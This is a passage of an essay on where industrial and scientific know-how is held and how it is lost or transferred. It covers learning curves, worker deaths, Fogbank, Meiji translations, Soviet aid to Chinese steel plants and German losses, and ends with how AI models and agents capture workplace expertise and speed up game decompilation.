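Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that the second shift might have learned everything in its week of watching. They think this unlikely, because the lessons had taken much longer to accumulate and the second shift did better than the workers it had watched. Syverson thinks the second-shift workers were probably less experienced on average, because senior workers tend to choose the first shift, but some may have built cars for years.

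When the product changed, the plant had to learn again. It introduced a second version of the car in December and a third in March, both on the same platform as the first. The second version started with far more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. The third still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, compared with about 8 for the others. While the plant was starting up the third version, defects rose by almost 30 percent on the first, the version most similar to it. Much of what the plant had learned was therefore solutions to one car's problems, and finding new solutions still took people's time.

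Car assembly is also a favourable case for storing know-how outside people's heads, because engineers have divided the work into tasks that a newcomer can learn quickly. Nuclear weapons designers train for ten years and could not hand over their work in a week.

### When an employee dies

It is hard to measure what a firm loses when someone leaves, because people often leave firms that are already in trouble. An unexpected death is a better test, since it usually has nothing to do with how the firm is doing.

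In *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2024), Jäger, Heining and Lazarus used German social security records to study about 34,000 worker deaths in small firms. They compared each firm with a similar one where nobody had died that year. The firms had about 14 employees on average, so a death took away about 7 percent of the staff. A year later, the firms that had lost a worker still had on average 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms. By the third year there was no clear difference.

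When a worker died, the surviving colleagues' pay rose by about 0.6 percent in the first year, and they became slightly more likely to stay. This suggests that some firms could not easily hire a replacement, since otherwise the death should not have affected what colleagues earned. Over five years the colleagues together earned about €4,241 extra, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual pay. The gain was larger for people in the same broad occupation as the dead worker, who could most easily fill in. When a manager or a highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less afterwards, perhaps because their own work had depended on that person, but these estimates are imprecise.

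Jäger and colleagues calculated from the changes in pay and hiring that replacing a worker costs a firm between 65 and 278 percent of the worker's annual salary. Surveys of firms usually put the cost of hiring and training at about 8 percent of annual pay. The higher figures also include the value of what the previous employee could do that a newcomer cannot, and the cost of keeping the remaining staff. These estimates depend on a model of how firms set wages, and Jäger and colleagues had no suitable data on output. The study therefore shows that experienced people are expensive to replace, but not how much know-how firms lost when workers died.

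Small firms are probably more vulnerable to losing knowledge when people leave than the car plant was, because hundreds of people at the plant did similar work. In a firm of 14, only one person may have a particular speciality.

The losses last longer for inventors whose co-inventors die. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) matched American patents to tax records and found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They compared the surviving co-inventors with the co-inventors of similar inventors who had not died. Eight years after the death, the survivors earned about 4 percent less than they otherwise would have, or $7,000 a year, and their patent output, weighted by citations from later patents, was 15 percent lower. The gap widened gradually, partly because an invention takes time to lead to a patent and then to income.

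The death did not have this effect on inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the deceased. Among those who had, the loss was larger for closer collaborators, and most of it came from inventions they could no longer make with the deceased. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that partners gradually learn how to work with each other, rather than simply being well matched from the start. Survivors kept their own skills and could look for new partners, but they lost an ability they had only when working with the deceased.

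Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022), in *Filling the Gap*, studied 845 inventor deaths in Germany and also found that surviving collaborators became somewhat less productive, except for those who worked for the same employer as the deceased. These coworkers were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think that employers who needed someone to carry on the work gave them more resources and better conditions. If so, the firms made up for the loss by spending more on the survivors, and the result does not show that they had kept what the dead inventor knew. The German study also covers fewer than a fifth as many deaths as the American one, so a modest loss inside firms would be harder to detect.

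### Learning and forgetting curves

After a death the rest of the firm goes on working, but when production stops, everyone gets out of practice at once. Economists describe this with a small addition to the learning curve:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of month t, measured in units of output, q(t−1) is what the plant made in the previous month, and λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Defects are proportional to K^(−b). When λ = 1, no experience is lost and the formula becomes the ordinary learning curve.

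Suppose b is 0.30, roughly the car plant's figure, and 95 percent of experience survives each month. If production stops for a year, q is zero and the stock of experience shrinks to 0.95^12, or 54 percent, of what it was. The plant then restarts with about 20 percent more defects than when it stopped, since 0.54^(−0.30) is about 1.20. The rise in defects is much smaller than the loss of experience because a plant learns far more from the first cars it builds than from later ones.

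Recovering from the halt takes longer than a year. At constant output, the stock levels off when a month's forgetting equals a month's production, which for λ = 0.95 happens at 20 months' output. After the halt, the stock is about 11 months' output. Another year at full production raises it to 15, and defects are still about 9 percent higher than before the halt. A plant that permanently makes a tenth as much eventually has a tenth of the stock and twice the defects. A small group of survivors running a factory at low volume would have this problem even if they never stopped production.

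Estimates of λ vary widely. In a 2000 paper, the economist Lanier Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. After output fell in the 1970s, Lockheed needed more labour per plane again, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that about 96 percent of experience survived each month. Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple had earlier estimated that only about 75 percent survived each month in the building of Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. In 2007, Peter Thompson used new data on the Liberty ships and found much slower forgetting, around 5 percent a month.

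Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant lost between 3 and 7 percent of its experience every week, which would be 14 to 28 percent a month. The table applies each rate to a year-long halt in production. It uses b = 0.30 throughout so that only the rate of forgetting differs, although the aircraft and ship studies measured hours of labour rather than defects.

| Estimate | Experience kept each month | Left after a year's halt | Defects after the halt (before = 1) |
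|---|---|---|---|
| Benkard, Lockheed TriStar | 96% | 61% | 1.16 |
| Worked example, close to Thompson's rate for Liberty ships | 95% | 54% | 1.20 |
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 75% | 3% | 2.8 |
| Levitt and colleagues, car plant | 72–86% | 2–16% | 1.7–3.3 |

The car plant's forgetting rate is hard to believe. If most of the lessons were in the layout of the line, they should not have faded by several percent a week while the plant was running. Levitt and colleagues found that allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit of their curve. The plant also introduced two new models later in the year, which raised defects for a different reason. The formula has no term for new models, so those extra defects could easily show up as forgetting in the fitted curve.

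The Liberty ship estimates have a similar weakness. Shipyards were hiring huge numbers of people and changing their equipment throughout the war, so the hours per ship could have changed for reasons other than forgetting. Thompson's lower figure, which is close to Benkard's, seems the better guide to a plant that keeps its buildings and can rehire some of its workers.

### Fogbank

The formula is little use for a halt of ten years or more, because by then the staff may have retired and the owner may have torn down the plant. This happened with Fogbank, a secret material in some US nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, was starting to refurbish the W76 warhead, which the Navy carries on submarines, and needed to make Fogbank again.

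*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NNSA had few records of how workers had made the material in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, leaving the NNSA with only a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests.

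The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new facility at its Y-12 site in Tennessee early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, use the pilot plant in the meantime and consider a substitute material. But the new facility, the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, started about a year late after a dispute over which safety rules applied. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004 on a smaller scale than planned. The agency had dropped the substitute at the start because it was confident that it could make Fogbank, having done so before, and because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests.

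In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for the production problems, $23 million for developing a substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. The $92 million figure sometimes quoted counts the substitute twice.

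The same audit describes a smaller case, in which the NNSA worked around its lack of know-how. The B61 bomb contained a plastic that the agency no longer made. The agency spent $11 million trying to develop a better one and failed. Eventually the military relaxed a requirement from the 1960s, and the NNSA took the old plastic from bombs it was dismantling. This worked only because the military also cut the number of B61s, so the agency had to refurbish fewer than a third of the bombs it had planned to.

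Some arms-control advocates think people draw the wrong conclusion from Fogbank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) criticised a newspaper article for blaming the delay on retiring experts, arguing that GAO had found terrible management and no general lack of expertise. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that supporters of a new type of warhead used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building it. NukeWatch thinks the NNSA only had to give production more emphasis.

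GAO's findings support much of this. The new facility started late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed, and GAO thought the NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan. Later GAO reviews found unrealistic schedules in several other warhead programmes. Better management would have made the relearning cheaper and kept it closer to schedule, but the agency would still have had to do it. The plan needed a two-year allowance because the agency could no longer make the material.

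In the questions and answers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said that it "did not lose the recipe" and had faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process, though it conceded that retirements had made these worse. It may have kept the written recipe, but a recipe that produced unusable material was not enough to make FOGBANK.

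According to *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential. The new facility removed the impurity by cleaning the ingredient more thoroughly. In the 1980s, the supplies and equipment had happened to leave it in, and the workers had not known that it mattered, just as some early laser builders had not known that the length of the wire mattered.

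Keeping the old plant running with the same supplies would therefore probably have prevented this fault. Keeping the old staff would not have been enough, though they might have recognised a bad batch sooner. The chip manufacturer Intel has a policy for this problem, called "Copy Exactly". When Intel moves a process to another factory, its engineers reproduce even details that seem irrelevant, because they cannot be sure which ones the process depends on.

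## What happened when one carrier was moved or destroyed

The Fogbank programme lost its experienced staff, its factory and its old supplies before anyone tried to make the material again, so nobody can work out how much each loss mattered. In other cases, governments, wars and accidents changed one carrier and left the others closer to intact. Japan acquired technical books in its own language. Chinese steelworks received Soviet machines, some with instructors and some without. Allied companies got German documents but not German experts, and German universities lost scientists from some departments and buildings from others. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, and in most of them something else changed too.

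### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Japan opened to Western trade in 1858, and the Meiji government took power ten years later, promising to seek knowledge throughout the world. For the next fifteen years manufactured goods stayed at about a quarter of Japan's exports. Between 1883 and 1896 their share rose to around 60 percent. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue that the rise came so late because Japanese manufacturers first needed books in Japanese on modern methods.

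Researchers searched library catalogues in 33 languages for books on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic, and about as few were in Japanese.

Vocabulary was a serious obstacle because Japanese had no words for the steam engine or the telegraph. If translators had each made up their own, readers could not have followed the terms from book to book. In the 1850s the shogunate, the military government that preceded the Meiji, had set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to work on this. Its translators built new terms from Chinese characters, which literate Japanese already knew, much as English speakers form technical words from Greek. The telegraph became *denshin*, from the characters for "electric" and "message".

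The institute published a pocket English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and its staff produced a much larger one in 1871, with many more technical terms. Japanese had gained only about 100 new words a year until the 1860s, but it gained around 500 a year after the pocket dictionary and over 1,000 a year after the larger one. American visitors had shown the Japanese a working locomotive and a telegraph machine in 1854, but this had hardly changed the number of new words a year.

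The state also supplied most of the translators. Among translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 whose biographies survive, 74 percent had government jobs. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that a rival could paraphrase. Japanese translators translated only 8 Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese, including original works, grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, more technical books than existed in 1870 in any European language except English and French.

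The founding of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill shows how slow the work was without dictionaries. The mill's adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, read Dutch but not English, so the lord who employed him sent an English book on spinning to Nagasaki for translation into Dutch. This took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa.

If the books caused the growth in exports, industries with more to learn from them should have grown faster. Juhász and colleagues gave each industry a score by comparing English technical manuals for that industry with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, with extra weight for distinctive terms. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

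score = (P · M) / (|P| × |M|)

P is the list for the patents and M the list for the industry's manuals. The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the length of the texts. The score is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and charcoal scored 0.007. The scores do not depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, which matters because the government might have favoured industries that were already doing well.

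Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had exports that grew about 12 percentage points a year faster from the early 1880s to the late 1900s, with a margin of error from roughly 6 to 19 points. Their productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. If two industries start with equal exports, and one's grow by 5 percent a year and the other's by 17 percent, the second exports about fifteen times as much after 25 years. Many of these industries probably started with almost no exports, which would help explain so large a gap. The scores account for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth among the 71 industries, so most of it had other causes.

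The timing is stronger evidence. From 1875 to 1880, exports grew more slowly in high-scoring industries, as they did in most poor countries. The pattern reversed around 1890, and the reversal was clear by 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji government took power. A cause dating from either event should have had an effect sooner.

The comparison with Europe and its offshoots is weaker than it first looks. Juhász and colleagues report that high-scoring industries did significantly better in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages than in other countries. But when their estimates are added up, an industry that scored one standard deviation higher grew 0.8 points a year faster in the four-language countries, which is close to nothing, and 7 points slower in the other countries apart from Japan. Books may have kept Britain and France from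 falling behind in these industries, but no other country had a surge like Japan's.

Japan relied on people as well as books. The government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked a total of 9,506 person-years, or about four years each. An official who bought machinery abroad had said that Japan should bring home a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, as well as a "dead" one. In 1871 the government sent about a hundred officials and students to study the West for two years. The new Imperial College of Engineering taught in English under a young Scot, Henry Dyer, and its students spent long internships in mines and companies. Juhász and colleagues cite work by the economist Serguey Braguinsky, who found that cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive in the 1890s than mills without one.

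Juhász and colleagues point out that the hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before exports changed. But a student who entered the engineering college in the 1870s would have reached a responsible job in the 1880s, just as the number of books took off. Engineers and books would also have helped the same mechanised industries most, so the scores cannot separate their effects. Juhász and colleagues claim only that the books were necessary, and the evidence supports this fairly well. Meiji Japan is a good example for economists who think codification is mainly a matter of cost, as long as they include the cost of teachers.

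### Soviet machines with and without instructors

China also published many technical books after 1949. It had about 1,000 in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, and many of the new textbooks were translated from Russian. Yet income per person was barely higher in 1961 than in 1950, which Juhász and colleagues blame on Mao's policies. In the same years, a quarrel between governments separated equipment from training in Chinese factories much more cleanly than anything had separated books from teachers in Japan.

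In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build heavy industry through the 156 Projects, of which 139 went ahead. Twenty of these were steel complexes with a total of 304 plants, and each plant was supposed to copy one of 14 Soviet plants. The Soviet Union promised each plant modern machinery, blueprints and experts who would stay for about three years. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning, taught supervisors quality control, and showed technicians how to run the machines.

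Almost everything arrived late because Soviet factories could not keep up with the orders, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. Interpreters also took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The plants ran on old Chinese equipment while they waited for the Soviet machines. In July 1960, after a political dispute, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped its deliveries. By then 98 of the steel plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

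Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used annual reports to follow all 304 plants until 2000. Three of them, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were supposed to copy the Red October plant in Volgograd, but what each received depended heavily on luck. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before reaching Tangshan.

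Gardner Clark, an American specialist on the steel industry, visited the plants in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel with systematic quality control. Tangshan had the same modern equipment, but its workers copied Soviet designs "without thinking" and had to scrap an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan still used its old equipment.

Plants that received only machines produced no more than unaided plants for the first two years, presumably because their workers were still learning to use them. Their lead reached 12 percent in the seventh year, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training used similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron, but produced 7.9 percent more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1 percent more after 20 and 48.7 percent more after 40.

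Besides teaching workers to operate the furnaces, Soviet experts introduced a sampling method that cut the time for checking the chemistry of hot metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were making it. They also taught preventive maintenance, and the trained plants had fewer unexpected stoppages. Some of the training helped plants set up their own research laboratories.

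These laboratories probably explain much of the growing gap. By the late 1960s newer methods had made the Soviet machines obsolete. China had little contact with the countries developing those methods, so its plants had to work them out largely for themselves. The trained plants were much more likely to adopt the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. They were also more likely to start continuous casting, in which molten steel solidifies as it moves through the equipment instead of in separate moulds. The machines-only plants were no more likely to adopt either method than plants that had received nothing.

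The gap was still widening after 40 years, when most of the people the Soviet experts had taught must have retired. An engineer aged 30 in 1958 would have been 70. The trained plants had opened schools for technicians and run courses for their engineers, including during the Cultural Revolution, when many Chinese universities were closed. The know-how had therefore outlasted the staff who first learned it and passed to people who never met a Soviet expert. This was a harder test than at the car plant, where the second shift joined while the first was still working.

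Giorcelli and Li's comparison works only if the delays happened by chance, and they have good evidence that they did. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, staff and productivity, and had followed the same trend for five years. The government did not later give the trained plants more raw materials or loans than the others.

Output figures may be exaggerated because managers in a planned economy had reasons to inflate them, though Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that others in the industry checked. They also counted nine plants as fully trained although the experts left a few months early. Most importantly for the question of carriers, no plant received training without machines. The study therefore shows that training made new equipment much more valuable, but not what the instructors could have achieved with the old equipment.

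Steel plants also need more than know-how from one source. Giorcelli and Li cite a study by Stephan Heblich and colleagues, which found that counties with any of the 156 Projects had lost their lead over similar counties by 2010 because they specialised too narrowly and innovated less. The plants with Soviet training could still have done better than others in the programme.

### German documents without the Germans

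The Allies did the opposite at the end of the Second World War, when they tried to take German industrial know-how mainly on paper. *Science, Technology, and Know-How*, by the historian Douglas O'Reagan (2014), compares the American, British and French programmes, which covered jet aircraft and synthetic fuel but also colour film, ceramics and butter-making machinery. According to a later summary by O'Reagan, the American programme screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and research institutes and selected tens of millions for reports that it sold to companies.

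Britain gave the work to the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-committee (BIOS), which recruited investigators from industry, gave them military uniforms and sent them to inspect German plants. One of its own reports put their number at 10,000, although O'Reagan later wrote of hundreds. BIOS wanted whole industries to benefit, so it put people from competing firms on the same team, where each could make sure the others left nothing out of the report. It then sent copies of the reports to public libraries in industrial cities.

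Companies soon complained that the reports were not enough. In July 1946 an official at the Ministry of Fuel and Power said that a firm wanting to copy a German machine or process would almost certainly need a closer look at it. The textile and chemical company Courtaulds had already sent a team to an I.G. Farben plant at Dormagen, but asked to go back because only the technicians there had the information it needed to build a new plant. The chemical manufacturers' association wrote that much of the know-how was "impossible to put into words". It expected visits to save firms much of the trial and error of starting up.

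The reports seem to have been prepared with care. The head of the American programme envied their polish, and the Soviet Union bought every one, at an estimated cost of more than $400,000 a year. Soviet buyers may have found them more useful than British buyers did, because the Soviet Union had also moved whole teams of German technicians and entire factories to its own territory.

From July 1946 British officials let individual firms send engineers to German plants for longer visits, with fewer reports to write. A separate panel under Sir Charles Darwin, a descendant of the naturalist, was already recruiting German specialists to work in Britain. Darwin thought employing Germans was far better than questioning them. But the new policy meant that firms would no longer benefit equally, because a German technician could work for only one firm at a time, whereas every firm in a city could borrow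 the same report from a library. Officials worried about giving a "favoured few" access to trade secrets, and approved the visits on condition that the German firms were paid. They also turned to patent law and licensing, which let British firms obtain know-how through continuing relationships with German ones.

The complaints are not entirely reliable evidence. A firm that hoped to spend several weeks inside a competitor's factory had a reason to say that a shared report was inadequate. O'Reagan's evidence on this point consists of letters and minutes, and nobody compared the output of firms that used the reports with that of firms that did not. Some firms also wanted more than knowledge. One veteran recalled that a British investigator had German machine tools shipped to his own company. Firms may also have been disappointed because there was less to learn than the Allies expected. In the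 chapter on the American programme, O'Reagan calls German technological superiority a myth.

Still, several government departments, a trade association and individual firms came to the same view within about a year, and the government changed its policy even though this was politically and legally awkward. So the difficulty was probably real, like the one British laser builders had in the 1970s.

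Written material helped Japan more than Britain for several reasons. Japanese translators worked from manuals and textbooks written to teach a trade, and many described machinery that British mills had used for decades. BIOS reports were visitors' accounts of processes, often new ones, that the visitors had never run. British companies also already had good technical libraries, so they mostly lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. Japanese readers also had instructors. Some of the large mills used translated instructions from the British machine builder Platt Brothers in their own training schools, so a worker could read about a spinning machine and then practise on one.

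### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unacceptable from German universities, and during the war Allied bombs damaged many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the bomb damage also varied. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these differences to estimate how each kind of loss affected scientific output.

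Losing 10 percent of a department's scientists, adjusted for their quality, cut its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted. Losing star scientists was especially harmful. Losing 10 percent of a department's physical capital cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss did not persist. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would take an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of physical capital would take it to the 48th.

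The dismissals deprived departments of individual scientists' knowledge, but also of teachers, collaborators and people who could attract good recruits, so part of the lasting damage was to the institution. Many of those dismissed went abroad and took their know-how with them.

The bombed departments recovered in a country where other people could still make bricks, glassware and microscopes. The comparison therefore shows that equipment is easier to replace than scientists when the people who make it survive, not that a laboratory needs equipment less than it needs scientists. Research also depends more on expensive machines now than it did in the 1940s.

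In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) measured the effect of losing equipment more precisely. They studied about a hundred fires, floods, crimes and other events that destroyed laboratory property in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone, and compared 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After a loss, the affected scientists published 16 percent fewer papers on average, and their output had still not recovered 20 years later.

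Scientists who lost instruments, samples or animals they had developed themselves suffered a lasting fall in publications, while those who lost only things they could buy from a supplier published less for two years at most. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed equipment and material worth an estimated $4 million. One of the scientists said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop and might take as long to replace.

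These scientists were alive and knew how they had made what they lost, but they still had to do the work again. An instrument or a strain can contain the results of years of trial and error, and its maker may not remember all of them.

Old equipment and materials can also hold researchers back. Heads of older laboratories who lost self-made material tended to change their research topics, and their output recovered. Those in very old laboratories who lost only ordinary equipment became more productive, probably because they got newer equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that heads of older laboratories are likely to be more senior and have better access to money and collaborators, which could also explain the recovery.

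Their result is compatible with Waldinger's, because a university department can recover by rebuilding and hiring new people even if some of the scientists who lost their equipment never recover.

In the table, "missing" means absent or much scarcer than in the comparison group, since none of these events removed a carrier completely.

| Case | Carrier present | Carrier missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
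| Japan before the 1880s | Foreign instructors, students sent abroad, some imported machines | Technical books in Japanese | Manufactures stayed at about a quarter of exports |
| Japan from the mid-1880s | The same, plus thousands of technical books and more engineers | None | Manufactures rose to around 60% of exports |
| Chinese steel plants with machines only | Soviet equipment and blueprints | People with Soviet training | Output up to 12% above unaided plants, with no clear lead after 20 years |
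| Chinese steel plants with machines and training | Soviet equipment, blueprints and trained staff | None | Output 49% above machines-only plants after 40 years |
| British firms with German reports | Written reports, British engineers and factories | People who had run the German processes | Firms found the reports insufficient and asked for visits and technicians |
| German departments after dismissals | Buildings, equipment and remaining staff | Dismissed scientists | Output 0.2 standard deviations lower for each 10% lost, with lasting effects |
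| German departments after bombing | Scientists | Buildings and equipment | Output 0.05 standard deviations lower for each 10% lost, with no lasting effect |
| Laboratories that lost self-made equipment or material | Scientists and their publications | Instruments, samples and animals they had developed | Lasting fall in publications, except in older laboratories |
| Laboratories that lost only purchased equipment | Scientists and their own instruments and material | Equipment that suppliers could replace | Fewer publications for two years at most |

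## How AI models change where knowledge is held

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is harder to classify as a carrier of knowledge than a furnace, a technical book or a dismissed scientist. Its developer gathers an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system predicts well how a passage continues. Anyone who has the file of finished weights can copy it exactly. A model is therefore a record made from other records, but people can ask it questions and it can carry out tasks.

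### A record that answers questions

Readers of a manual must work out which parts apply to their problem, whereas someone with a faulty furnace can describe the fault to a model and get an answer about it. This helps with the difficulty faced by Naur's second team of compiler programmers, who had good documents but did not see how they applied to their own problem. A model connected to a computer can also write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program. Developers call a system that works this way an agent. All of this requires a computer, since nobody can read a model's weights without one.

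A model also starts with only what people have recorded. The early articles on the TEA laser left out the length of the wire. A model trained on them might still have suggested a short wire, because electronics textbooks explain inductance, but it could hardly have suggested rubbing a silk thread behind the ear to grease it.

But people can leave evidence of know-how that they never put into words, for example when they choose one piece of work over another. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million such judgements on 2.8 million texts, including which papers won prizes and which code changes reviewers accepted. They predicted the judgements from written criteria and automatic checks, then compared the results with those of a model trained directly on the texts and judgements. The criteria and checks accounted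 for at least 85 percent of the predictable part in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for 61 to 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap between the two methods tended to be larger where more people took part in judging, as one would expect if Collins is right about collective tacit knowledge.

Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the rest, but they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge. Their figures are for recognising good work, which is easier than producing it, so they do not give the missing percentage for know-how. They do show that model weights can hold patterns nobody managed to write down, as long as people left enough examples.

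### How firms collect what workers know

Call centres record conversations, which gives AI models plenty of examples to learn from. The clearest case in *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 customer-support workers. Workers who got an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful colleagues became 15 percent more productive on average, and novices gained most.

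*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares what experts do with what they say they do. The study used 700 online maths lessons in which a child made a mistake and an expert teacher wrote a reply. The AI model GPT-4o read examples and wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. About 450 people with no experience of teaching maths then answered children's mistakes, some with guidance and some without. Those given GPT-4o's steps answered more like the experts than those given the steps that expert teachers had described in interviews.

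GPT-4o also scored the replies, though Cho and colleagues checked its scores against experienced tutors' ratings. They measured the quality of the replies, not what children learned from them. The result supports Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. But GPT-4o put the missing part into words, so at least some of it was what Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could have written down.

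Other firms write the know-how down for AI agents to use. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) reports that Yahoo has 87 "skills", which are packages of instructions for doing a job the company's way. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. Bakal works at Yahoo, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

An AI agent can also interview employees. *Expert Mind* (2026) proposes a system for the energy industry that turns experts' spoken and written accounts into a searchable store. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that questioned staff, all simulated by AI models, about a company's data table. The agent recovered the full description in 94.9 percent of 864 runs, even without direct access to the only specialist. Real employees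 might withhold knowledge to protect their jobs, which the simulated staff had no reason to do.

In a survey reported in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), over 80 percent of workers said they had know-how beyond what was in their company's documents, in areas such as dealing with clients. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later version of the paper's experiment, with 971 people. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, and 41 percent of this group refused to share their past survey answers for $10, compared with 25 percent of the control group.

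Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, asked 61 professionals to complete a simulated task from their own occupation. Afterwards, 96.8 percent of one group let human professionals reuse their know-how, while 76.7 percent of the other group let AI systems reuse it. Many in the second group worried about losing control of their know-how or being replaced.

In Cullen and colleagues' model, a worker who reveals more today makes it easier for the firm to manage without them tomorrow. Holding back knowledge therefore makes sense for the worker, but it lowers output and makes the AI worse. Letting each worker sell their own data does not solve the problem. If ten workers know the same thing, the firm needs to buy it from only one of them, so the others have little to bargain with. Workers can avoid this by bargaining as a group.

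These experiments involved small sums or simulated work. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a larger test under way at a consulting firm, which has invited about 5,000 employees to build AI agents from their own knowledge. Half the teams can earn recognition and promotion for doing so. The trial runs until July 2027.

Workers have some reason for caution, because a firm cannot easily give captured know-how back. Ekelhart and colleagues follow a support worker who corrects an AI assistant by granting a customer a hardship exception. The firm logs the correction, reviewers turn it into an approved example, and engineers use it to train the next assistant. The firm can delete the log entry, but it has no reliable way to remove one person's contribution from the new assistant's weights. A worker who leaves still has their judgement but loses access to the assistant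 it helped to train, which the firm keeps.

Logs and chats record little manual skill. In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) designed a network in which employees' AI assistants query one another for lessons from past work. Sundaresan expects such systems to capture only relational knowledge, not bodily skill or knowledge that a group holds collectively. In the opinion piece *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, the consultant Holmes (2026) argues that new factory employees will still need supervised practice.

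### Rebuilding a game's source code

Sometimes the experts are gone and only the product survives. A video-game company's programmers write source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for the processor, and customers get only the instructions. If the company loses the source code, hobbyists can try to recover it by "matching decompilation". They write new source code, run it through the same compiler and revise it until the output is identical to the original game.

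Reverse engineering a moderately sized video game used to take a team years. In October 2026 the website decomp.dev, which hosted tools for this work and tracked its progress, announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, as saying that AI speeds up the work significantly when people guide it and review the code.

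Software suits this kind of recovery because the finished game contains every instruction that the processor carries out. A bar of steel contains the right elements but no full record of the heating and rolling that produced it. Comparing each attempt with the original is also quick and exact. If an agent can compile and compare a piece of code every ten seconds, it can make 100 attempts in about 17 minutes. TISCO also needed about 100 experiments in its last push to make pen-tip steel, but each one used metal and furnace time.

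Hobbyists can also use an exact copy of the old compiler. The NNSA could not get an exact copy of the ingredients for Fogbank.

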